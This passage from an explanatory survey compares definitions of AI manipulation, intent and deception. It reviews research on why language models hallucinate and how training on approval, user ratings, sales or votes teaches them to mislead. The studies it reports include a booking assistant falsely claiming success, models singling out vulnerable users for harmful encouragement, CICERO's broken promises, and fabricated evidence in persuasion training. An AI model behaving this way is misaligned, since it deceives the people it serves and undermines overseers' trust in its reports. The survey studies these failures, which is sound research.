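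An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with too little data or training may never learn that worrying people increases its reward. Conversely, Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of an untrained system that behaves manipulatively by chance. A more ordinary case is a language model that has picked up manipulative language from novels and the internet. Its pre-training rewarded it for predicting text, which it could do without affecting any reader.

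These diagrams are also hard to draw for real conversations, where it isn't obvious how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that applied the diagrams to language models.

### Intent in a machine

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends to do something if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use this definition to distinguish a system that manipulates people systematically from one that did so once by accident. It doesn't imply that the system is conscious or relieve its designers of responsibility.

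They describe two tests. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test is roughly that a system intended an action if:

1. It actually performed the action.
2. It could have done something else.
3. By its own model of the world and its own utility function, it expected the action to turn out at least as well as any alternative.

Hal Ashton's test, which draws on criminal law, is about results. A system intends a result if:

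1. It had alternatives to the action.
2. It can observe when the result occurs.
3. It foresees that the action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use Ashton's test to explain what would make a manipulative technique "purposeful".

The news app passes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test if it chose the water story after comparing 13 minutes with 10. It is harder to say whether the app intended to worry the resident. Ashton's test would require it to have some way of detecting her worry and to foresee that the article would cause it. A simpler app might have learned by trial and error that stories about water lead to more reading, without predicting anyone's mood, and it would then worry her without intending to.

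Both tests are difficult to apply to language models, because any model of the world they have is hard to read from their connection strengths. Watching how a system adapts may be easier. In later work, Kenton and colleagues described agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A tester could send the seller's chatbot a visitor who has no children and is proud of her vegetable garden. If the chatbot stops mentioning babies and starts describing what lead does to tomatoes, it is adapting in a way that preserves its influence, which makes that influence look more planned than accidental.

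It isn't obvious that a definition of manipulation should include intent. Without it, a system could count as manipulative because of one random experiment during training, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even people can manipulate without intending to, by pursuing an aim and being reckless about how they achieve it, which is close to Klenk's view. Intent to influence isn't enough to make a system manipulative, since a program that teaches mathematics is supposed to change what its students believe.

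### What people notice, and whether they end up worse off

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them, but people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether a chatbot steered them may itself prompt them to say yes. Researchers could also test how well people understand the system, such as by having them predict what it will do. This is a demanding standard because even developers don't fully understand their own models.

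It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for influence to count as manipulation. A visitor to the filter seller's website knows she is talking to a chatbot and can guess that it favours filters. She may not know that its system prompt includes an instruction to convince her that the water is unsafe, and she almost certainly doesn't know how its developers trained it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer will suit every situation.

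They think manipulation probably has to be covert to some degree. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Open guilt trips are the main challenge to this argument. Covertness isn't enough by itself. In Klenk's example, a nurse who assists in an operation isn't manipulating the patient, even if the patient doesn't notice what the nurse is doing.

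Harm seems easier to define. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by which an action harms a person if, on balance, she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires working out what would have happened without the action. Comparing the resident before and after she used the news app isn't enough, because people change anyway and good reporting is supposed to change them. Comparing her with how she would have been without the app means deciding what would replace it, which might be articles in random order, the newest articles first or a rival's app. If her politics would have become more extreme without the app, someone also has to decide whether preventing that harmed her.

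Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. This approach relies less on outsiders' values, though people may approve of their new opinions just because they now hold them.

Harm isn't necessary for manipulation if people can be manipulated for their own good, and it isn't sufficient because sound advice can lead to harm. Some researchers have proposed ignoring harm and counting all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that teaches mathematics would then count as manipulative, even though its students may have asked for that influence.

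### Definitions from Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem of intent in *Alignment of Language Agents*. As Carroll and colleagues report, their definition requires that the person's response benefit the system, and it describes three ways manipulation can happen, which closely match Noggle's three families: the person's deliberation is bypassed, the person ends up in a faulty mental state, or there are repercussions for not complying. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the definition is broad enough to include a harmless story that plays on its readers' emotions.

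El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them also at Google DeepMind, define manipulative output without mentioning either intent or benefit to the system. It has three parts:

1. The output is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine the independence, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

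Rationally persuasive output shares the first part but works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The arguments must also suit the audience. El-Sayed and colleagues consider overwhelming people with technical terms they can't understand to be manipulation disguised as reasoning.

El-Sayed and colleagues use the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion to separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by undermining someone's reasoning, and only manipulation causes it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows, and rational persuasion can also cause it, as in the example of the child with an unknown allergy. They focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

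Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build on this work but describe manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing people's capacity to reason. This makes intent part of the definition again, but their measurements don't depend on it. They estimate process harm by counting a model's manipulative cues, and outcome harm by whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm, but causes outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change is against the person's interests.

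A clumsy appeal to fear that fools nobody arguably hasn't undermined anyone's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues defend measuring such attempts because they may harm people whether or not they succeed, and because a model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe before its release. The second, practical reason is stronger. A count of manipulative cues shows how often a model uses objectionable tactics, but it is weaker evidence that anyone's reasoning has suffered.

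Akbulut and colleagues also use persuasion as an umbrella term that includes manipulation. Others, including Susser and colleagues, reserve the word for influence through reasons, which makes manipulation its opposite. Carroll and colleagues draw a similar contrast, based on whether people know about the influence and accept it.

Much of this disagreement is about how to define persuasion, but the definition affects how to read an experiment. If persuasion means giving people reasons, a finding that a chatbot is highly persuasive is fairly good news. If it also includes manipulation, the same finding doesn't show whether the chatbot informed people or frightened them. Jones and Bergen prefer the broader definition because people or models told to change someone's mind tend to mix reasons with manipulation.

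The narrower usage also makes it easy to assume that any influence other than rational persuasion or coercion must be manipulation. Noggle warns against combining that assumption with the view that manipulation is always wrong. Together, the two would imply that giving reasons is the only acceptable way to influence anyone, which would rule out dressing up for an interview.

### An open guilt trip

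Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the trip is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should feel guilty. Janice cancels the trip.

Mike isn't hiding anything, so on the hidden-influence account he hasn't manipulated Janice. Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that he either persuaded or coerced her, but neither description fits well. She may still think that New York is safe, and her parents' worry leaves her with more than one acceptable option. A defender of the hidden-influence account could say that she notices the guilt trip but not how strongly it affects her. Klenk answers with other cases, including a Twitter user who becomes more resentful even though she knows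 that her feed favours posts that stir up emotion and that the people posting them want to provoke her.

The trickery view's answer depends on whose standard it uses. By Mike's standards Janice's guilt is appropriate, so he isn't manipulating her, but by an objective standard it may well be excessive, in which case he is. The pressure view counts what Mike says as manipulation. Klenk does too, even though Mike gives Janice a reason of sorts, since she might want to consider her parents' distress. Klenk's test is whether Mike would have said it even if it had given her no reason to stay at home.

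A companion chatbot that told its user how lonely it would be without her would be guilt-tripping her. A definition that requires manipulation to be covert might not cover this. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the hidden-influence definition with approval, but their account covers guilt trips because it also includes influence that triggers emotions people are conscious of and that run against their better judgement.

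### A nudge that helps

A nudge changes how people see a choice without removing any of the options. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive rather than that 10% die. Suppose the operation is the patient's best option and the surgeon chooses the first wording for that reason.

Defenders of nudges say that a surgeon's choice between quoting the survival rate and the death rate can't be manipulation, because the surgeon has to describe the risk somehow. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, choosing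 a description for its effect isn't excused merely because every description has some influence.

Klenk would call a surgeon manipulative for describing a risk in words meant only to get the patient's consent, but would allow that doing so might be justified. On Noggle's mistake account, whether the surgeon is manipulative depends on whether the wording makes the patient misjudge the risk or corrects a fear that was already too strong. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that process harm can occur without outcome harm, so a good result doesn't show that the wording was harmless. They list defaults and framing among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, whereas Akbulut and colleagues say that nudging is distinct from manipulation. The two positions are compatible if a nudge becomes manipulative only when it makes people's decisions worse.

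### An accurate argument for one side

Suppose a chatbot gives a resident five true and relevant facts in favour of buying a filter and leaves out all the facts against it. This seems to meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion, since it offers relevant facts. But they also list cherry-picking as a way a system can alter the choices people think they have.

Every argument leaves something out, so selecting facts to favour one side isn't always manipulation. On the hidden-influence account, it depends on whether the audience knows the speaker is taking a side. A jury knows that the defence lawyer works for the defendant and that it will also hear from the prosecution. Someone asking a chatbot for neutral advice has no such warning, so the same selection of facts can mislead her about what kind of conversation she is having.

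Disclosure may not be enough, though. A chatbot could tell customers that it works for the filter company and still choose its facts purely for their effect, which Klenk would count as manipulation. The trickery view could also count this as manipulation, because the facts could draw a customer's attention away from what matters most even if she knew who was paying for them.

Akbulut and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to avoid selecting information. Their comparison group read information cards instead of talking to a model, but the researchers had also chosen those cards to favour one side. They therefore couldn't distinguish the model's manipulation from ordinary advocacy by one-sidedness alone.

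A more useful check is to supply what the argument left out. Akbulut and colleagues hold that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, and people can't scrutinise evidence they haven't seen. The resident is in much the same position as the jury if she asks for the case against buying a filter and the chatbot gives it fairly, but not if it changes the subject back to her baby.

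## How models come to produce falsehoods, and when that is deception

A chatbot's answer doesn't show why the chatbot gave it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that wrongly tells a user that a supplement "has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety". The model may have lacked accurate information and produced something plausible. It may have learned in training that people reward agreement, and so agreed with the user's apparent belief in the supplement. It may be giving her false hope to further an objective, such as keeping her talking. Or a company that sells the supplement may have told it to make the claim. The user reads the same words in every case, but on most accounts of deception, whether the model or anyone else deceived her depends on which explanation is right.

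### Errors that nobody asked for

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Models produce falsehoods partly because pre-training rewards them for giving realistic text a high probability. Such text often states people's birthdays, so a model that predicts it well will state them too, even for an obscure person, when nothing in the data favors one date over another. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would predict what people write very badly.

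Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing two tasks: writing true statements and recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones. A language model can sort them if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The better it avoids writing falsehoods, the better it must be at this sorting:

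$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model's output is false, and err$_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ is small if the model's probabilities match how often such statements really occur. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is close to zero. If $\delta$ is also close to zero and the model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least about 20% of the birthday statements it writes will be false. This holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

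Models are most likely to get arbitrary facts wrong when the training data rarely mention them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate for such facts. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once indicates how many the data leave out. They found no such statistical reason for false references to books and articles, which usually appear more than once, so those must have other causes. A model may also make errors because it is bad at a task. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials.

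Real training data also contain falsehoods that models can repeat, and models encounter others when they look things up. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers compete on discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model would score higher by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising uncertainty, since a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the others.

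Hallucinations count as misinformation here, but Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, argues that they are a distinct form. They come from a system that has no beliefs or intent and is not trying to communicate anything. Fact-checking and similar remedies often assume that a message has a human author, and a hallucination may have no author to challenge. Somebody may still be responsible for it. Air Canada, for example, ended up in a legal dispute after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares.

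### False text on request

A model can also write falsehoods because someone tells it to. If it complies with a request for a fake news story, it is working as an instruction-following program should, and the user is the one who plans to mislead.

When a person uses a model, intent is easier to find because the person's state of mind can stand in for the model's. Someone who uses a model to write scam emails is as guilty of fraud as if they had written the emails themselves. But this substitution doesn't always work. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, imagines a political campaign that has a model write a personal text message to each voter. The staff want the messages to be persuasive, but some might contain false claims that nobody on the staff asked for or knows about.

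Tarsney proposes that AI-generated content include a record of its prompt, so readers can see whether someone encouraged the model to mislead them. This would expose the filter seller who asked for an article about a contamination that never happened. It would be less effective against the campaign, whose prompt might look harmless.

### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to mislead without anyone asking for it, if misleading answers score well. Developers can't have people judge every answer during training, so they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. The first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve of confident arguments, the reward model will tend to score those arguments highly, whether or not they are right.

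Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In a programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

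The researchers then had 35 people judge the answers about the passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. After training, people approved of the output more often, although it was barely more accurate. They also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
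|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests the students thought to run.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems with the passage task. Wen and colleagues had cut the passages so short in training that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. They also hadn't shown the passages to the reward models, which left those models little to score except how an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems and switched to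 a newer model with room for the full text. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of the truth.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, since human judges often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human study. Their newer model also explains some of the difference, because it stopped trading accuracy for reward even when they restored the original problems. Still, the original experiment now supports only the narrower conclusion that when a score can't depend on whether an answer is true, training makes the answer look more true.

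### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real when developers train on ordinary users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or down. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped to demonstrate it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings.

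In one setting the model tried to book travel for a user, but the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the other settings it learned to encourage users' harmful habits, to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful action they were considering, and to agree with their political views, however extreme.

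The model also learned which users to mislead. In a setting where users talked to it as if to a therapist, the researchers had only 2% of users rate harmful encouragement highly. The model identified these users from what it knew about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed almost no change because they didn't involve the users the model had learned to exploit.

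The researchers tried to prevent this in two ways. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to change how the model treated users, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model discouraged people from booking instead. A filter that catches false statements can therefore leave a model with an incentive to manipulate people without saying anything false.

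Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, designed so that harmful replies would earn good ratings. The results therefore show the effect of training on such ratings, not how often real users give them. They argue that the 2% result makes this limitation less important, because a small minority of real users would be enough to have this effect.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

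Companies and campaigns have their own reasons to train models on what people buy or vote for. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated three such markets: product sales, elections and social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had said about both messages.

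They did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which they had instructed to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article. With the second method, the percentage of messages that it flagged changed as follows:

| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
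| Misrepresented products | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Election disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it raised the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

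The absolute changes are smaller than the percentages suggest. Even the 188.6% rise took disinformation from fewer than two posts in a hundred to fewer than five, and Llama's posts became more accurate. El and Zou's best-known figures also combine results from different models. Their abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, election disinformation didn't rise on average, though misrepresentation of products still did.

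El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This is good evidence that skill learned from a simulated audience carries over to people. It doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them, since GPT-4o found none in most of the descriptions.

A later experiment found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, which was a larger language model. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was

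$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of convicting and $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third turn. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the prosecutor stuck to the evidence. With a juror who started at 10%, the smaller model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points, while its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

Sound tactics, such as appeals to logic, also went with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of winning. Telling the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable, or showing it clean examples first, helped only until training for persuasion eroded the effect. Deducting points for each bad tactic more than halved the number used, but it reduced pressure more than distortion, and the models' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter.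 The experiments involved only models, and the one that played the juror also checked for invented claims.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short, 50-step run of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in how often a model deceived people, whether the reward favoured business or honesty. Supervised fine-tuning for honesty did make the model lie less often.

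### Definitions of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without literal beliefs or goals, as long as its behaviour regularly leads people to false beliefs and what it gains by this explains the behaviour. Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances. Meta intended CICERO to be largely honest, but when playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there. The booking assistant also fits the definition, since it regularly misled users and earned good ratings for it.

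Park and colleagues don't count hallucinations as deception, because they are accidents, but they do count a model that repeats common misconceptions because it was trained to imitate people. The line between the two is hard to draw, since a hallucination such as an invented birthday also comes from imitating text. Shi and colleagues say they adopt Park and colleagues' definition, but they leave out the requirement that the system be pursuing some outcome other than the truth, and so they count hallucination as "behavioral deception". *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues' paper, uses a stricter definition that requires the false belief to benefit the system.

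Ward and colleagues (2023) start from a definition of deception that philosophers commonly apply to people. As Tarsney quotes it, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one doesn't believe to be true. Ward and colleagues formalize this definition with cause-and-effect diagrams similar to those used for incentives. Their tests for belief and intention depend only on a system's behavior, so they don't require consciousness.

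*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the test for intention with a game. A defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker can't see which. The defender always stands its ground, even when weak, so the attacker doesn't attack. If the attacker would refrain from attacking whatever the defender did, the defender would retreat when weak, which would reveal its weakness. The defender gave up this honest policy only to keep the attacker from attacking, so it intended that effect.

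A tester could do the same with the booking assistant by guaranteeing it a good rating whatever it said. If it then admitted the error, it had lied to get the rating. Creating a false belief in the user would be only a means to that goal, but anything done as a means to a goal is still intentional.

The requirement about belief is harder to check. Wei and colleagues asked the models acting as prosecutors whether claims they had invented were accurate facts about the case. The models accepted some of them as true, more often after training than before, and more often when asked during the trial than outside it. The invented claims were therefore a mixture of lies and errors. The researchers then trained the models to recognise invented claims almost perfectly, but the models kept using bad tactics about as often as before. A model that can recognise a claim as false and makes it anyway is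 a better candidate for deception in Ward and colleagues' sense.

Tarsney judges statements by their effect on people, which avoids questions about the model's mind. People are in "semi-ideal conditions" for a question if they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and had enough time to think about it. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from the belief they would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move them away from the choices they would endorse.

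Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that her water is unsafe, but would put it at 2% if she had full information. A message that raises her estimate to 40% is deceptive. If she instead started at 60% and full information would raise her estimate to 70%, a message that raised it to 95% would also be deceptive, because it exaggerates, even though it moves her in the right direction. It doesn't matter whether the message is true, what its author intended or whether she notices the influence.

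Tarsney judges deception by the person's own informed view because a standard based on the facts might allow a system to mislead people for their own good, for example by hiding a vaccine's side effects so that they correctly believe it is safe. But semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee good reasoning, and some people would keep a false belief even after seeing all the evidence. A true statement that talked them out of it would, oddly, count as deceptive. Tarsney also estimates that testing a single model properly against this standard would take thousands of hours of human work, and so suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context.

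### Indifference to the truth

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and fails. They prefer the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for talk that is indifferent to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. In their view, ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which is speech without concern for truth. They are less sure that it produces "hard" bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

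This view fits Shao's point that a hallucination has no intent behind it, but it treats the lack of concern for truth as the problem. It is also too broad. If everything a model writes is bullshit because of how the model works, then its correct answers are bullshit too, and the word no longer distinguishes them from incorrect ones. Models are also not completely indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its statements are accurate, and much post-training rewards accuracy.

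In *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how indifferent a model is to the truth by comparing its claims with its own estimates of what is true. Their index is high when the two are unrelated. It is low for an honest model, and also for a consistent liar, which claims the opposite of what it estimates to be true. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more indifferent. They also counted paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as a form of bullshit.

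### Five cases

The accounts of deception and manipulation can now be compared on the same examples:

- **Invented notice.** A chatbot tells a resident about a boil-water notice that the town never issued.
- **Commissioned article.** The filter seller has a model write a false story about contamination and publishes it on a site that looks like a local paper.
- **Conspiracy chatbot.** A man sincerely but wrongly believes that the water company is poisoning the town on purpose. He sets up what looks like a neutral advice page, with a chatbot that he has told to convince visitors by whatever arguments work.
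- **Vote-trained model.** A campaign trains a model purely on which messages win votes. The model writes that an opponent voted to close the hospital, which is false. Nobody on the campaign asked for the claim or noticed it.
- **Selective advice.** A resident asks the seller's chatbot for neutral advice. On the seller's instructions, it gives every visitor five true facts in favour of a filter and leaves out that tests found the water safe.

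| Account | Invented notice | Commissioned article | Conspiracy chatbot | Vote-trained model | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception: Park and colleagues | No | By the seller | Yes | If part of a pattern | Yes |
| Deception: Ward and colleagues | No | By the seller | Not by the man, perhaps by the model | Perhaps | By the seller |
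| Deception: Tarsney | Yes | Yes | For most visitors | Yes | Yes |
| Bullshit: Hicks and colleagues | Yes | The model's text | The model's text | Yes | The model's text |
| Manipulation: Susser and colleagues | No | Yes | Probably | Perhaps | Yes |
| Manipulation: Noggle | No | Yes | Depends on the standard | Perhaps | Yes |
| Manipulation: Klenk | No | Yes | Yes | By the campaign | If chosen only for effect |
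| Manipulation: El-Sayed and colleagues | Yes, if read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The invented notice counts as deception for Tarsney because it moves the resident away from what she would believe if she were fully informed. If it makes her buy bottled water that she would otherwise not have bought, it is also manipulative. Tarsney is proposing a strict standard for AI, one far from ordinary usage. Park and colleagues treat the notice as an accident, and Ward and colleagues would find no intention behind it. Most accounts of manipulation similarly exclude it because nobody was trying to influence her. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition doesn't mention intent, so a false answer that misrepresents the facts and worsens her decision could meet it. But "misrepresenting" is better read as more than being wrong, since otherwise every serious mistake would be manipulation.

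The disagreement over the commissioned article is about who deceived the readers. The seller knows that the story is false and wants readers to believe it, so he deceives them by any of these definitions. The model probably doesn't intend to deceive them. It would write the same article whether or not anyone would believe it, so the readers' beliefs don't explain what it does. Park and colleagues likewise separate falsehoods that people make with AI from deception that a system has learned. On Frankfurt's view, the seller is a liar rather than a bullshitter because he pays attention to the truth he is hiding, and only the model's text could be bullshit.

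The man with the conspiracy theory isn't lying, so he doesn't deceive anyone in Ward and colleagues' sense, and Frankfurt wouldn't call him a bullshitter. His chatbot might deceive people in Ward and colleagues' sense if it treats the theory as false in other conversations and changes its arguments when they fail to convince. Park and colleagues' definition requires neither condition, so the chatbot deceives people under it by regularly producing false beliefs in pursuit of converts. Under Tarsney's account, the answer depends on the visitor, because someone who would still believe the theory after reading all the evidence hasn't been led away from their informed view.

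Whether the man manipulates his visitors also depends on which account of manipulation we use. For Noggle, the answer again depends on whether we judge the appropriate amount of fear by the man's own standard or an objective one. Klenk would point to the instruction to use whatever works. Because the page hides its purpose, Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation if the chatbot also exploits weaknesses in how people decide, as a chatbot free to use any argument probably will. El-Sayed and colleagues would count its false claims as misrepresentation either way.

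A single false claim from the vote-trained model isn't enough to show deception in Park and colleagues' sense. El and Zou's Llama model wrote election disinformation in 5.08% of its messages before it was trained to win votes and 6.41% after. About four in five of its later falsehoods might therefore have occurred without any reward for votes, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them. To call the hospital claim deception, Ward and colleagues would need to know whether the model treats it as false and would drop it if the votes were certain.

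The same uncertainty affects some accounts of manipulation. Noggle's account covers the false belief, but an honest mistake can also produce one, and it isn't clear that anyone here played a trick. Voters know that a campaign wants their votes, so for Susser and colleagues only the claim's falsity is hidden, and hiding that needn't exploit a weakness in how voters decide. Klenk's account is clearer to apply, because the campaign chose a training method in which it didn't matter whether messages gave voters any reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues can ignore the campaign's intentions and look at what the message does.

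The selective advice contains no false statement, yet all three definitions of deception cover it. The seller wants the resident to believe that her water is unsafe, knows that it isn't, and has arranged for every visitor to get the same kind of advice. The advice is also misinformation, because as a whole it misleads her. The accounts of manipulation apply much as they did to the earlier one-sided case for a filter. Here the resident asked for neutral advice, so the seller's bias is hidden from her. His instruction to leave out the tests suggests that he chose the facts only for their effect. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition remains unclear about true but cherry-picked facts.

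Researchers have hardly tested models for deception through statements that are true but misleading. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed tested whether models make things up, but only three touched on such statements.

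## Classifying the false text and its techniques

A test for misleading text covers only the kinds of text its designers included, and they often take those kinds from a published classification. Some classifications sort messages by topic, source and what is wrong with them. Others sort messages by the persuasion techniques they use, such as frightening people or quoting an expert. Researchers who use only one approach will overlook some cases, because a false statement may use none of these techniques and a frightening message may be true.

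### What is wrong with the content

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, classify misinformation from language models along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Type | Fake news, rumours, conspiracy theories, clickbait, misleading claims, cherry-picking |
| Domain | Healthcare, science, politics, finance, law, education, social media, environment |
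| Source | Hallucination, arbitrary generation, controllable generation |
| Intent | Unintentional, intentional |
| Error | Unsubstantiated content, total fabrication, outdated information, description ambiguity, incomplete fact, false context |

"Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?" takes its types of misinformation from earlier research and bases its sources on ways people might realistically use a model. A hallucination can come from an innocent request for a news story. In arbitrary generation, the user asks for misinformation and lets the model choose the claim, perhaps within a given topic. In controllable generation, the user supplies a text, and the model rewords it, makes it more convincing, expands it or distorts it.

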